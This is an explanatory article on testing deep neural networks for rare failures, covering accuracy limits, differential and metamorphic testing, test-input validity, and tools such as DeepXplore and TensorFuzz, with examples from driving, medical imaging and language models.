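# Testing deep neural networks for rare failures: outputs, activations and weights

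## What is a corner-case failure, and why can a model with high test accuracy still have one?

A deep neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which a computer sets by working through examples. Engineers use these networks to recognise objects in images, steer cars, detect malicious software and generate text. A well-trained network gives the right answer on nearly all ordinary inputs, but it can still give a wrong answer on an unusual input, and may do so every time that input comes up. These errors are called corner-case failures, and a branch of software testing has developed to find them.

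In a recent example, from April 2026, an empty robotaxi belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down, and drove on, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a notice that Waymo filed with the US road-safety regulator. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. The trouble came from the combination of a flooded lane and a fast road, neither of which is unusual by itself. The notice concerns the whole driving system and Waymo left the cause blank, so the failure may not have involved a neural network. Since the car did detect the water, the fault may well lie in what the software did next. In a second notice that July, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo reported that its cars might enter freeway construction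 zones at speed, and it named failure to recognise the zone as one possible reason.

### The parts of a network

A network consists of neurons arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through an activation function to produce its activation. One of the most common activation functions is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with inputs 0 and 1 and no biases. A neuron with weights 4 and 1 outputs 4·0 + 1·1 = 1. Another, with weights 0 and −2, has a sum of −2, so it outputs 0.

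The first layer holds the input, such as the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, and the last layer produces the answer. In a classifier, the last layer has one number per class. The softmax function converts these numbers into non-negative scores that sum to 1, and the class with the highest score becomes the label. The inputs at which the label switches from one class to another form the decision boundary.

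Training adjusts the weights to reduce the errors on labelled examples. It uses gradients, which give the rate at which one quantity changes as each of several others changes. During training, the input stays fixed and the gradient shows which way to move the weights. A tester can instead fix the weights and use the gradient with respect to the input to find which small change to a picture would raise a particular score or activation. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017), the first white-box testing tool for deep neural networks, used this method.

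### Rare inputs and wrong outputs

Some engineers use "corner case" for any input on which a model behaves wrongly, and others use it for rare combinations of input values, according to *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (2021), a survey of AI safety methods. The survey adopts the first meaning, which leaves no way to ask how often a model fails on rare inputs. Two separate terms are more useful. A corner case is an input, or a combination of conditions, that is rare in normal use and in the test data. A failure is a wrong output on a valid input.

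Rare inputs and failures overlap only partly. Xia, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing the Long-tail in Embodied Urban Navigation*, trained a model on videos of people walking through cities to plan short routes for a mobile robot, then scored 287,820 further episodes. An episode counted as rare if its combination of objects and movement was among the 5% most unusual, and as hard if the planned route was among the worst 3% on either of two error measures, which made 4.92% of episodes hard. Of the rare episodes, 14.48% were hard, and 24.18% of the hard episodes were rare. These published shares are not quite consistent, since they imply that about 8% of episodes were rare, not 5%, and "hard" means worse than the rest, not necessarily dangerous. Even so, rare episodes were more likely than average to be hard, though most were not, and about three quarters of the hard episodes were not especially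 rare.

Rarity also depends on what it is measured against. Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, use the training data. They call an input with its correct label a corner case if their joint probability under that data is close to zero. They distinguish a new object in a familiar scene, such as an unfamiliar animal on the road, from a change to the whole image, such as fog. By this definition, fog stops being a corner case as soon as the developers add foggy images to the training set. The definition is useful for thinking about what a model has had a chance to learn, but it doesn't measure how often fog occurs on the road, and the two can differ greatly. Schmidt and his co-authors point to an earlier scheme that classed a traffic jam as an anomaly, although BMW and Daimler sell automated driving systems that work only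 in traffic jams.

Adversarial inputs need to be treated separately from naturally rare inputs, such as images of fog or floods. To make one, an attacker or tester starts from an ordinary input and searches for a small change, often one that a person cannot see, that flips the model's answer. The resulting pattern of pixels would almost never arise by accident, so how often a deployed model meets one depends on whether anyone is attacking it. A tester who finds a thousand adversarial images has therefore learned very little about how often naturally rare inputs occur. The two categories overlap somewhat, because a tester can run the same kind of search while allowing only changes that could happen in the world, such as dimmer light.

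### What an accuracy score leaves out

Developers usually split a collection of labelled examples at random, train the model on one part, and measure its accuracy on the other, the test data. This reveals whether the model has only memorised its training examples, but it cannot reveal gaps in the collection, because a condition missing from the collection is missing from both parts.

Even if a test set includes a condition, the condition may be too rare to noticeably change the accuracy score. Suppose a condition occurs once in 10,000 inputs, and the model fails on it every time. A test set of 10,000 random inputs will contain it once on average, and has a probability of 0.9999^10,000, or about 37%, of not containing it. If it appears once, accuracy falls by 0.01 percentage points, and the developer has one more error to explain among perhaps several hundred. In deployment, the same rate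 can produce many failures. Waymo provides over half a million trips a week, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026), so a condition met once in 10,000 trips comes up about 50 times a week.

Xia's team put the general point as a formula. Sort the inputs into patterns z, let p(z) be the frequency of a pattern and r(z) the model's average error on it. The overall error is then

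R = Σ p(z) · r(z).

Even a pattern with the largest possible r(z) adds almost nothing to R when p(z) is small, because R weights r(z) by p(z). The same value of R can therefore result from infrequent errors on every pattern or from total failure on one of them, and the difference matters to a patient or passenger who depends on the model.

In medical imaging, the neglected patterns need not be as rare as one in 10,000. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, 2019) examined models trained on coarse labels, where one label covered several visibly different conditions. Performance on clinically important subsets differed by up to 20%. A subset of inputs that share a recognisable property is called a slice. Developers can report accuracy for each important slice, but only if they know which slices matter.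 Such failures still occur in medical imaging, and *Beyond Metadata* (2026) describes how they gather in technical, anatomical or demographic slices that do not always match the patient information developers have. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) observes that public leaderboards for language models rarely break results down by slice.

Language models also provide some of the clearest examples of failures confined to a narrow set of inputs. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) took school mathematics problems and generated about 100,000 variants of each by changing the names and numbers. In one problem, half of a juggler's balls are golf balls, and some fraction of the golf balls are blue. About 82% of the errors that gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, made on this problem came when the fraction was 2/7. With 84 golf balls, for instance,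 it gave 2/7 of 84 as 12 instead of 24. A tester would have had no reason to single out 2/7 in advance. On another problem, two models both scored above 99.9%, but one failed 2.4 times as often as the other (0.0614% versus 0.0254%), a difference that an ordinary accuracy table would not show. Kim's team used small, cheap models, so these figures are weak evidence about the largest ones.

### Why code coverage does not help

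A standard precaution against untested behaviour in ordinary software is to measure statement coverage, the share of a program's statements that at least one test has executed. If a program misbehaves only when the input equals one particular value, the statement that handles this value does not run until a test uses it. Until then, the coverage tool marks it as unexecuted, so testers can see what they have missed. Full coverage does not prove that the program is correct.

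A neural network's code multiplies, adds and applies the activation function, layer after layer. It runs the same steps whatever the input, so it has no statement that only rare inputs reach. How the network tells a cat from a lorry, and how well, depends on its weights, which the code treats as data. Pei and colleagues found that in most of the networks they tested, a single randomly chosen input executed 100% of the code, which a code coverage tool would count as complete testing, but activated fewer than 10% of the neurons.

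### Three kinds of access

The other ways a tester can look for untested behaviour depend on which parts of the network the tester can inspect. Output-based testing uses only the inputs and outputs, including softmax scores if the model provides them. White-box testing also uses the activations and gradients while the network runs. In weight inspection, the tester judges the network from its stored parameters, without running it on any test input.

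A very small network makes the difference plain. It takes two inputs, x1 and x2, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The correct output is always 1. The network computes

1 − 20 · ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1.9).

The network has one hidden neuron, with two incoming weights of 1, a bias of −1.9 and an outgoing weight of −20. The neuron outputs 0 unless x1 and x2 add up to more than 1.9, which happens only when both are close to their maximum. These inputs form a triangle in one corner of the square of all possible inputs. Two of its sides have length 0.1, so its area is 0.1 × 0.1 / 2 = 0.005. The network's output is too low on that 0.5% of inputs, and it is −1 at the very corner, where both inputs are 1. The network is exactly right everywhere else, so its accuracy is 99.5%.

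If a tester can see only the outputs and tries 100 random inputs, the chance that all of them miss the triangle is 0.995^100, or about 61%. Reducing that chance to below 5% takes 598 tests. Until a test lands in the triangle, every output is exactly 1, so the tester can't tell from the results where to look.

Even if the same 100 tests all pass, a tester with access to activations can see that the network's only hidden neuron output 0 every time, so the tests never exercised that neuron's part of the function. The gradient of the final output doesn't help the tester reach it. That gradient is zero at every input tried so far, because the neuron is off and small changes to the input don't turn it on. But the sum inside the neuron, before ReLU cuts it off at 0, increases with x1 and x2, so the tester can follow the gradient of that sum directly to the corner.

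A tester who has the weights can find the failure without running the network. The incoming weights and the bias show that the neuron switches on when x1 + x2 exceeds 1.9, and the outgoing weight of −20 shows that the output then drops. This gives the entire failing region and its exact probability, whereas the other two testers would have found only single failing inputs. The tester must also know that the right answer is always 1. If the right answer also dropped in that corner, the same neuron would be correct, and neither its inactivity on other inputs nor its weights would show the difference.

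### Why the clues fade in large networks

Untouched neurons are normal in a large network, unlike in a network with one hidden neuron. Pei and colleagues ran ten random test images through each of three networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They counted a neuron as active if its output, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 within its layer, exceeded 0.75 for at least one image. Only 0.3% to 1.5% of the neurons were active, so a tester who treated every untouched neuron as a warning would have had to investigate more than 98% of the network. Ten images is very few and 0.75 is a strict threshold, but larger test sets can also leave many neurons untouched. All 10,000 test images of handwritten digits in the MNIST collection left between 16% and 42% of the neurons untouched in three much smaller networks.

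Tests can also activate every neuron and still miss a failure. Pei's team imagine a classifier that sorts pictures into faces and cars, with one neuron that responds to noses and another that responds to red. Random test pictures of faces activate the first and pictures of red cars activate the second, so both look well tested. But a picture of a clown with a red nose activates both at once, and the network labels the clown a car. The tests never activated the two neurons together, and there are far too many combinations of neurons to test them all. Fifty ReLU neurons, each either on or off, allow up to 2^50 patterns, more than a thousand trillion, although many of these may be impossible for any real input to produce. Researchers have had to settle by experiment whether the share of activated neurons, called neuron coverage, is still a useful guide for testers.

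Weights are hard to interpret for related reasons. The size of the −20 in the small network means little by itself, because 1 − 2 · ReLU(10·x1 + 10·x2 − 19) is the same function, with the same failures, and its outgoing weight is only −2. We can interpret the small network only because its weights apply directly to inputs whose meaning and range we know. Deep inside a large network, a weight multiplies the activation of another hidden neuron, which depends on thousands of others in the layer before. To find out whether some input drives a given neuron to a harmful value, we have to reason through all those layers at once. Huang and colleagues report that the exact version of this problem is NP-complete, meaning that no known method solves it efficiently in every case. Even if we solved it, we still wouldn't know how often such an input occurs, because that depends on the distribution of inputs,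 which the weights don't specify. The triangle, for example, has a probability of 0.5% because both inputs are uniform between 0 and 1.

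## How can a tester tell that an output is wrong when nobody has labelled the input?

Every test needs a way to decide whether the output is right. Software engineers call this an oracle, and the difficulty of getting one is the oracle problem. An oracle for a program that sorts numbers is easy to write, because it only has to check that no number is smaller than the one before it and that none is missing. Nobody can write a comparable check for whether a photograph shows a cat. If they could, they would not need to train a network to recognise cats. Developers rely on human labels instead, but Ben Braiek and Khomh (2018), in *On Testing Machine Learning Programs*, describe manual labelling as very expensive, slow and prone to error. Rare failures add to the expense, because a tester who draws inputs at random may have to label thousands to find one failure. Testers also generate images by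 computer, and these have no labels.

Testers can check whether a model's output is consistent with the outputs of other models on the same input, or with the same model's output on a related input. Neither comparison needs a label for the input, but consistent answers can still be wrong.

### Comparing several models

In differential testing, the tester gives the same input to several systems built for the same task and looks for differences in their outputs. Suppose three classifiers receive a photograph of a road sign half covered in snow. Two of them output "stop" and the third outputs "speed limit". The sign cannot be both, so the tester knows without a label that at least one classifier is wrong. Pei and colleagues' DeepXplore, which searches for inputs that make networks disagree, brought the method to deep learning.

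The method comes from ordinary software, where a disagreement is stronger evidence of a bug. Engineers use it to test compilers, and *Machine Learning Testing* (2019), a survey, cites an estimate that 5% to 27% of the test oracles for deep learning libraries work this way. Two libraries that multiply the same matrices should get the same result, apart from rounding, so any larger difference points to a bug. But nobody expects two trained models to compute the same function. Each has its own errors, and *Testing Deep Learning Models* (2022) points out that a disagreement doesn't show which model is wrong.

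When the two models disagree, the comparison model may well be the wrong one. If the model under test errs on 1% of inputs, the comparison model errs on 5%, and the errors are independent, then only the comparison model is wrong in more than 80% of disagreements. The method works best when the comparison model is more accurate than the model under test, but then the developer could often deploy the comparison model instead.

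With three or more models, the tester can take the most common answer as a provisional label. For the snowy sign this would be "stop", and the tester would record a failure by the third classifier. Voting looks very good on paper. If three models each err on 5% of inputs, independently, then two or more of them are wrong on

3 · 0.05² · 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%

of inputs. But all of this gain comes from the independence. If the same 5% of inputs mislead all three models into the same wrong answer, the vote is wrong 5% of the time as well, and the tester sees no disagreement on any of those inputs.

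### Do models make the same mistakes?

Pei and colleagues acknowledged that differential testing misses any error that all the models share, but they thought this mattered little in practice because developers build and train most networks independently. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019), however, reported that comparing several networks passed some corner cases as correct because all the networks gave similar labels, and flagged several inputs that were correct. The paper adds that the same experts may have built all the networks available for a task, using the same methods.

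More recent figures, from language models, don't support the assumption of independence either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Two models answering at random among four options would do so a third of the time. On one set of questions, a Google model and a model from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, did so 99.87% of the time, and these shared errors covered about 22% of all the questions. That pair is an extreme case, but in general, the more accurate two models were, the more their errors coincided. A tester who switches to more accurate comparison models will therefore have fewer errors to worry about, but may detect a smaller share of those that remain.

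*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. If the three models are equally noisy, averaging their forecasts reduces the variance of the error only about as much as averaging 1.2 independent forecasts would. Some of this correlation would appear even among perfect forecasters, because an event nobody could foresee makes every forecast wrong in the same direction. The correlation is therefore weaker evidence of shared misconceptions than correlated errors on questions of fact would be.

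*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested majority voting among fifteen models on multiple-choice questions. The majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the correct answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A tester who had no answer key and used the vote to judge the best model would record a correct answer as a failure on at least 6.2% of the questions, because the vote is wrong on 15.7% of them and the best model on only 9.5%.

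Weaker models probably made this vote less accurate. A panel of equally strong models might do better, although strong models are also the most likely to share errors. Image classifiers trained on the same public dataset could share errors for similar reasons, but perhaps at quite different rates.

### Changing the input

Metamorphic testing needs only one model. The tester changes an input in a way that has a known effect on the right answer, then checks whether the output changed accordingly. *DeepRoad* (2018), a paper on testing driving models, explains the idea with the sine function. A tester who doesn't know the sine of 0.7 can still check that a program returns the same number for 0.7 and 0.7 + 2π, and that number with the opposite sign for −0.7. Such a rule is called a metamorphic relation.

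A tester can check a model that steers a car from camera images in the same way. Darkening a picture of the road should not change the correct steering angle. Mirroring the picture from left to right should change the angle's sign, at least on an empty road where it doesn't matter which side the car drives on.

The best-known early study is *DeepTest* (Tian, Jana and colleagues, 2017), which tested three models that had come second, third and sixth in a steering-angle prediction competition run by the online-course company Udacity. The researchers changed the brightness and contrast of road images, shifted, scaled, sheared, rotated and blurred them, and added fog and rain with Photoshop filters. If the change was not too large, a car should have steered almost as before.

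The difficulty is how much variation to allow. Slightly different angles are equally safe on the same road, so a tester who insists on identical angles will get many false alarms. Tian's team tied the tolerance to the model's usual error and accepted an output if

(θ̂ − θₜ)² ≤ λ · MSE.

Here θ̂ is the human-labelled angle for the original image, θₜ is the model's angle for the altered image, MSE is the model's mean squared error on the original images, and λ is a number the tester chooses. The rule needs human labels only for the original images, and each label can be reused for any number of altered copies.

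This check can be loose. DeepTest divided all steering angles by 25 degrees, the largest possible, so that they ran from −1 to 1. One model, Chauffeur, had an MSE of 0.06. If that figure is on the same scale, setting λ to 5 allows a squared error of 0.30, which is an error of 0.55, or nearly 14 degrees. On a straight road, where the labelled angle is 0, DeepTest would therefore report a failure if Chauffeur steered 16 degrees to one side in fog, but not if it steered 10 degrees, although a car that held that angle would soon leave the road.

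For the simple alterations, the team also ignored any setting, such as a rotation of 30 degrees, that changed the model's average error by more than a second threshold, ε. This filter makes sense because a large rotation may well change the right answer. But it would also remove a setting at which the right answer stayed the same and the model failed on nearly every image, which a tester would want to know about.

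With λ at 5 and ε at 0.03, DeepTest reported 6,339 errors: 4,448 in fog, 741 in rain, 820 from a search that combined alterations, and 330 from simple alterations. The team checked the reports by eye and judged 130, about 2%, to be false alarms. The total depends heavily on the tolerance λ. As λ rises from 1 to 10, the fog errors drop from 9,018 to 2,801 and the simple ones from 23,391 to 3. One model, Rambo, produced 4,112 of the fog errors, almost two thirds of the 6,339, and these look more like repeated instances of one weakness than thousands of separate faults.

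Later tools kept the metamorphic relation but replaced the filters. *DeepRoad* turned ordinary road scenes into rainy or snowy ones using a generative adversarial network, in which one network learns to make images and another learns to tell them from real ones. According to *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023), DeepRoad's images were better than DeepTest's, but the tester had to train the generator first.

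More recent tools use diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until an image appears. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (Weissl, Riccio and colleagues, 2026) presents one such tool, HyNeA. It generates a street scene, then adjusts the scene until an object detector no longer finds something it found before, such as a car. As in DeepTest, the tester assumes that the right answer has not changed. If the adjustments have erased the car, that assumption is false and the detector has made no mistake.

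### Does the altered image still show the same thing?

A square-root function can reject a negative number, but a network that classifies animals will accept a photograph of a car and label it as an animal. Riccio and Tonella (2022) give this example in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* and define a valid input as one that a person can confidently give a label from the task. An image can be valid without being realistic, since people can still recognise a dog in a heavily edited photograph.

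Checking that an input is valid isn't enough, though, because altering it may also have changed its correct label. Suppose a tool starts from a handwritten 5 and alters it until the classifier outputs "6". The result may be a smudge, which is invalid, but it may also be a clear 6. In that case the input is valid and the classifier is right, but the tool will still report a failure.

Riccio and Tonella measured how often both problems occur. They ran five test generators on classifiers for handwritten digits (MNIST), photographed house numbers (SVHN) and general photographs (ImageNet). Each tool produced 100 misclassified images from each digit collection, all starting from a 5, and four tools also produced 20 from pictures of pizza. They then asked 220 people what the images showed. Two people judged each image, and the researchers left out images on which the two judges disagreed.

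On average, people found 96% of the handwritten-digit images valid and about 81% of the house-number images. Only 38% of the valid house-number images still showed a 5. The label changed most often with DeepJanus, which redraws a digit from its outline, and Sinvad, which alters a compressed version of the image inside a generative network. People recognised 90% of Sinvad's house-number images as digits, but only 9% of those were still 5s, so roughly 8% of its reported failures were genuine.

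The human judgements contain errors too. People judged that only 50% of the valid house-number images generated by DLFuzz, which adds faint noise to an image, kept their original label. Noise that faint should rarely turn one digit into another, so some of the apparent label changes are probably people misreading images that are only 32 pixels wide and sometimes include neighbouring digits.

Human checks are also slow, so researchers have built automatic validators. The two in this study use a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to rebuild it. The autoencoder learns from the same images as the classifier under test, and it rebuilds unfamiliar kinds of image badly. The validator rejects an image if the rebuilt version differs too much from the original.

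The validators matched human judgement 78% of the time overall, but made some severe errors. DeepXplore's handwritten digits, unlike the training images, often had a background that was not fully black. One validator rejected 65 of the 75 digits that people could read, and the other rejected 60. Both accepted all 18 that people could not read. On ImageNet, both accepted every image, including some of Sinvad's in which people saw no real object. Neither validator checks whether the label has changed.

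A deeper problem is that these validators treat images unlike the training data as probably invalid, and the rare inputs that testers look for are often unlike the training data. For example, people found 61% of DeepJanus's black-and-white house numbers valid, but one validator accepted none of them and the other accepted 1%.

### Generators that stay closer to real images

Better generative models have reduced the problem for some kinds of image. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) compared variational autoencoders, generative adversarial networks and diffusion models as sources of test images, using 364 human assessors. Each generator altered correctly classified images until the classifier's answer changed. With the larger of two starting step sizes, this worked on at least 97% of the images for every generator,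 so the raw number of failures was almost no help in judging which generator was better. The table gives the results for the diffusion model at that step size.

| Starting images | Misclassified after alteration | Valid, according to both assessors | Valid and still in the original class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 87 | 35 | 12 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 95 | 22 | 4 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 87 | 54 | 37 |
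| Teddy bears (ImageNet) | 87 | 82 | 46 |
| Pizzas (ImageNet) | 73 | 73 | 63 |

Of the 429 apparent failures, 162 (38%) were genuine. The diffusion model did well on pizzas and badly on digits, perhaps because it was originally trained on colour images. The generative adversarial network did better on handwritten digits, with 42 genuine failures out of 96. Researchers still most often rate test generators by how many error-revealing inputs they produce within a given budget, according to the survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025). That measure would rank the house numbers in the table, with 4 genuine failures, above the pizzas, with 63.

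Limiting how far the generator strays from typical images can keep more of its images valid. In *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026), this raised the share of handwritten digits that passed a human check from 44% to 80%. The check was small, with two assessors and only 25 images in the unrestricted case. The drawback is presumably that the generator produces fewer unusual images.

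HyNeA, the diffusion tool described above, does better on photographs. In Weissl and colleagues' survey, people judged that 79% of its ImageNet images still showed the original object, compared with 29% and 46% for two earlier tools. About a fifth of HyNeA's apparent failures may therefore not be real failures. The survey had only 20 valid responses, and respondents agreed only moderately. It also left out the street scenes, so the 79% may not apply to driving, where missing an object matters far more.

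### Unstable answers and wrong answers

Even with a perfect alteration, a metamorphic test measures whether a model is robust, while a tester wants to know whether it generalises. Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl distinguish these properties in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*. Let f(x) be the model's answer to an input x, x′ an altered version of x, and y the right answer. A model is robust if f(x) = f(x′) for small changes or ordinary corruptions, and it generalises if f(x) = y on new inputs. A tester can check robustness without knowing y, but needs y to check generalisation.

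If the alteration preserves the right answer but the model's answer changes, at least one of the model's two answers is wrong. The wrong one may be its answer for the original image, so a tester can't assume that added fog caused the error. If the model's answer stays the same, both answers may still be wrong. For example, a classifier that labels every mule a donkey, whatever the lighting, will pass every brightness test on images of mules. DeepTest's rule can catch such errors because it compares the model's output with a human label, but only where someone has labelled the original image.

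Whether a test catches an error depends on which relation the tester chooses, as the juggler problem from the first section shows. Asked for 2/7 of 84 golf balls, the model answered 12 instead of 24. If a tester changes the juggler's name and the model makes the same mistake, it answers 12 again and the test passes. If the tester doubles the number of balls, the same mistake gives 24 instead of 48, and the test still passes because the model's answer has doubled as it should. Comparing the model's answers for 2/7 and 1/7 of the balls would catch the error, provided the model gets 1/7 right, because the first answer should be twice the second and both would be 12. But a tester would have little reason to try that comparison without already suspecting that the model has trouble with the fraction.

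## How does a white-box search find inputs on which a network fails?

A tester who can read a network's activations and gradients can use its response to each altered input to choose the next alteration, as well as applying fixed changes, such as adding fog, and checking for failures. DeepXplore, which Pei and colleagues built in 2017, searches this way. Later tools also use the network's response but replace the gradient with other ways to guide the search, so researchers can study how much the gradient contributes.

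### DeepXplore step by step

DeepXplore needs at least two trained models for the same task and a set of unlabelled seed inputs. It starts from a seed that every model puts in the same class, c, and picks one model at random. The aim is to change the seed until this model leaves class c while the others stay in it. At each step, DeepXplore changes the input x in the direction that most increases

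Σ Fₖ(x)[c] − λ₁ · Fⱼ(x)[c] + λ₂ · fₙ(x).

Here Fⱼ(x)[c] is the chosen model's score for class c, and the sum is of the other models' scores for that class. The last term, fₙ(x), is the output of a neuron that DeepXplore picks at random at each step from those no test has activated yet. The tester sets λ₁ and λ₂. A larger λ₁ increases the weight on lowering the chosen model's score relative to keeping the other scores up, and a larger λ₂ increases the weight on activating new neurons relative to making the models disagree.

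One step has four parts:

1. Compute the gradient of the whole expression with respect to the input.
2. Edit the gradient so that the change it describes could happen in the world.
3. Multiply the edited gradient by a step size, s, and add the result to the input.
4. Run all the models on the new input. If the chosen model now disagrees with the others, save the input as a test and move to the next seed. Otherwise, take another step.

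DeepXplore cycles through the seeds until its tests reach the tester's target for neuron coverage, the share of neurons activated. It stops at that target regardless of how many disagreements it has found.

The second part matters because an unedited gradient would change each pixel by a different amount and cover the picture in noise. Pei's team wrote three rules for images. The first makes every pixel brighter or darker by the same amount, to imitate a change in lighting. The second confines the changes to one small rectangle, to imitate something blocking part of the lens. The third darkens several tiny patches, to imitate dirt. For Android apps, DeepXplore may add entries to the manifest, the file in which an app declares its permissions and components, but may not remove any. The altered malware therefore still works.

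### One step with numbers

Suppose two models each take two inputs and output a score, where a score above 0.5 means "yes". The first model computes σ(2x₁ + x₂) and the second computes σ(2x₁ − x₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. At the seed input (1, 0), both scores are σ(2) ≈ 0.88, so both models answer "yes".

DeepXplore picks the second model to deviate. With λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 0, it tries to increase the first score minus the second. The slope of σ at 2 is about 0.105, so the first score has the gradient 0.105 · (2, 1) and the second has 0.105 · (2, −1). Subtracting them gives (0, 0.21). The first component is zero because changing x₁ would move both scores equally, so only changing x₂ separates the models.

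A step of size 10 adds (0, 2.1) to the input, giving (1, 2.1). The step crosses the second model's decision boundary at x₂ = 2. The first model now scores 0.98 and the second 0.48, so they disagree and DeepXplore saves the input. A disagreement doesn't show which model is wrong.

The other settings change the path. With λ₁ = 2, the same step leads to about (−1.1, 3.1), where the second score has fallen to 0.005 but the first has also fallen, to 0.72. If λ₁ is 1 again and the search has the added goal of activating a neuron whose output is x₁ and whose threshold is 1.5, then with λ₂ = 0.1 the step leads to (2, 2.1). This point activates the neuron, but the scores are 0.998 and 0.87, so the models still agree and the search has to continue.

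### What DeepXplore found

Pei and colleagues tested 15 models, three for each of five datasets, and started from 2,000 random seeds per model. The table gives the number of disagreements for each model and the average time taken to find the first on a laptop with a graphics card.

| Task | Disagreements, by model | Seconds to the first |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1,073; 1,968; 827 | 0.62 |
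| Photographs (ImageNet) | 1,969; 1,976; 1,996 | 1.06 |
| Steering a car (Udacity) | 1,720; 1,866; 1,930 | 0.55 |
| Detecting malicious PDF files | 1,103; 789; 1,253 | 0.16 |
| Detecting malicious Android apps | 2,000; 2,000; 2,000 | 7.65 |

These add up to 24,470 disagreements from 30,000 starts. In one, a steering model correctly turned left at a bend, but turned right, towards the guardrail, when DeepXplore darkened the picture slightly. In another, an Android malware detector classified a malicious app as harmless after DeepXplore added entries to the app's manifest, including a permission to make phone calls.

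The total counts disagreements, so it is a poor measure of how many separate weaknesses the models have. Pei's team point out that a tester can produce any number of such images from one cause by making tiny changes to an image that already makes the models disagree. If a steering model goes wrong whenever the road is dark, every seed image that DeepXplore darkens enough adds one to the count.

The lighting rule also limits what we can learn about gradients from the image results. Pei's team used only this rule for the image and driving counts. It changes every pixel by the same amount, so the search can only make an image brighter or darker, and the gradient only determines which. A tester without gradients could try all the brightness levels and would find much the same failures.

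To measure the coverage term's effect, the team ran DeepXplore on MNIST three times with the term (λ₂ = 1) and three times without it (λ₂ = 0). DeepXplore found 776, 680 and 658 disagreements with the term and 871, 789 and 734 without it, so including the term reduced the number found by between 10% and 14%. It also raised a measure that the team call diversity by between 7% and 30%, but raised neuron coverage by little more than one percentage point.

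But this measure of diversity is the average distance between a generated image and its seed. Under the lighting rule, that distance is how much brighter or darker the image has become. The result therefore shows that the coverage term led to larger changes in brightness, which is weak evidence that it led to more kinds of failure. Determining whether neuron coverage is worth pursuing requires a different kind of experiment.

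Pei's team also used the failures to retrain three digit classifiers. They added 100 generated images to the 60,000 original ones, labeled each generated image by a majority vote of the models, and trained for five more rounds. Accuracy improved by 1 to 3% more than when they added 100 random or 100 adversarial images. In the main experiment, these classifiers already scored between 98.3% and 99.0%, so they could gain less than two percentage points. A three-point difference would require either a lower starting accuracy in the retraining experiment or some harm from the random and adversarial images. The experiment covered only small digit classifiers, so developers can't assume the same gain elsewhere.

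### Fuzzing: keep any input that does something new

Programmers have long tested ordinary software by fuzzing, which means running a program on randomly altered inputs. A coverage-guided fuzzer keeps an altered input if it makes the program run code that no earlier input reached, and later alters that input further, so small random changes can accumulate.

*TensorFuzz* (Odena and Goodfellow, 2018) adapts this loop to neural networks. A network runs the same code on every input, so the tool detects new behaviour from activations instead. It records the activations of one or more layers as a list of numbers and finds the most similar list from the inputs it has already kept. If the two lists are further apart than a set distance, it treats the new input as new behaviour and keeps it. TensorFuzz is a white-box tool because it reads activations, but it doesn't use gradients. It makes new inputs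 by adding random noise to an image, or by inserting, deleting or replacing a random character in a text.

In the first experiment, Odena and Goodfellow looked for inputs that make a network output NaN ("not a number"), the result of an invalid calculation such as zero divided by zero. They trained a digit classifier with a deliberately unsafe formula and checked that no image in the MNIST collection triggered the error. In each of ten runs, TensorFuzz found an image that did, while random search found none in ten runs of 100,000 images each. Because the fault was planted, the experiment shows that the fuzzer can find rare errors of this kind, but not how common they are.

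A gradient would have been little use here, because the search would need a quantity that increases as the input gets closer to failure. There is no obvious way to measure how close an ordinary number is to being NaN.

The second experiment compared a digit classifier with a compressed copy of itself, which stored its numbers with 16 bits instead of 32. The two gave the same answer on all 10,000 test images. With changes of at most 0.4 per pixel, TensorFuzz made them disagree for 70% of the images it started from, while random search with the same number of alterations found no disagreements. Disagreement is a better oracle here than it is for DeepXplore's separately trained models, because the copy is supposed to match the original. Any difference is a fault in the compression, even if the copy gives the right answer.

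TensorFuzz's advantage over random search was less consistent on a small language model trained on Shakespeare. Odena and Goodfellow gave each method 24 hours to find opening text that made the model repeat a word or produce one of ten forbidden words. Both methods found repetitions. TensorFuzz got the model to produce six of the forbidden words, and random search got it to produce one.

A fuzzer can waste most of the seeds a tester gives it. TensorFuzz prefers recently added inputs, so it tends to keep altering descendants of the same few seeds. Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner (2026) measured this in *FuzzInsight* on four image collections, using every correctly classified test image as a seed. With TensorFuzz's selection rule, only 7% of the seeds led to any failure. An earlier tool, DeepHunter, makes an input less likely to be chosen each time the fuzzer uses it. That rule raised the share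 to 65%. Vekariya's team raised it to 78% by also capping how often the fuzzer may alter the descendants of one seed.

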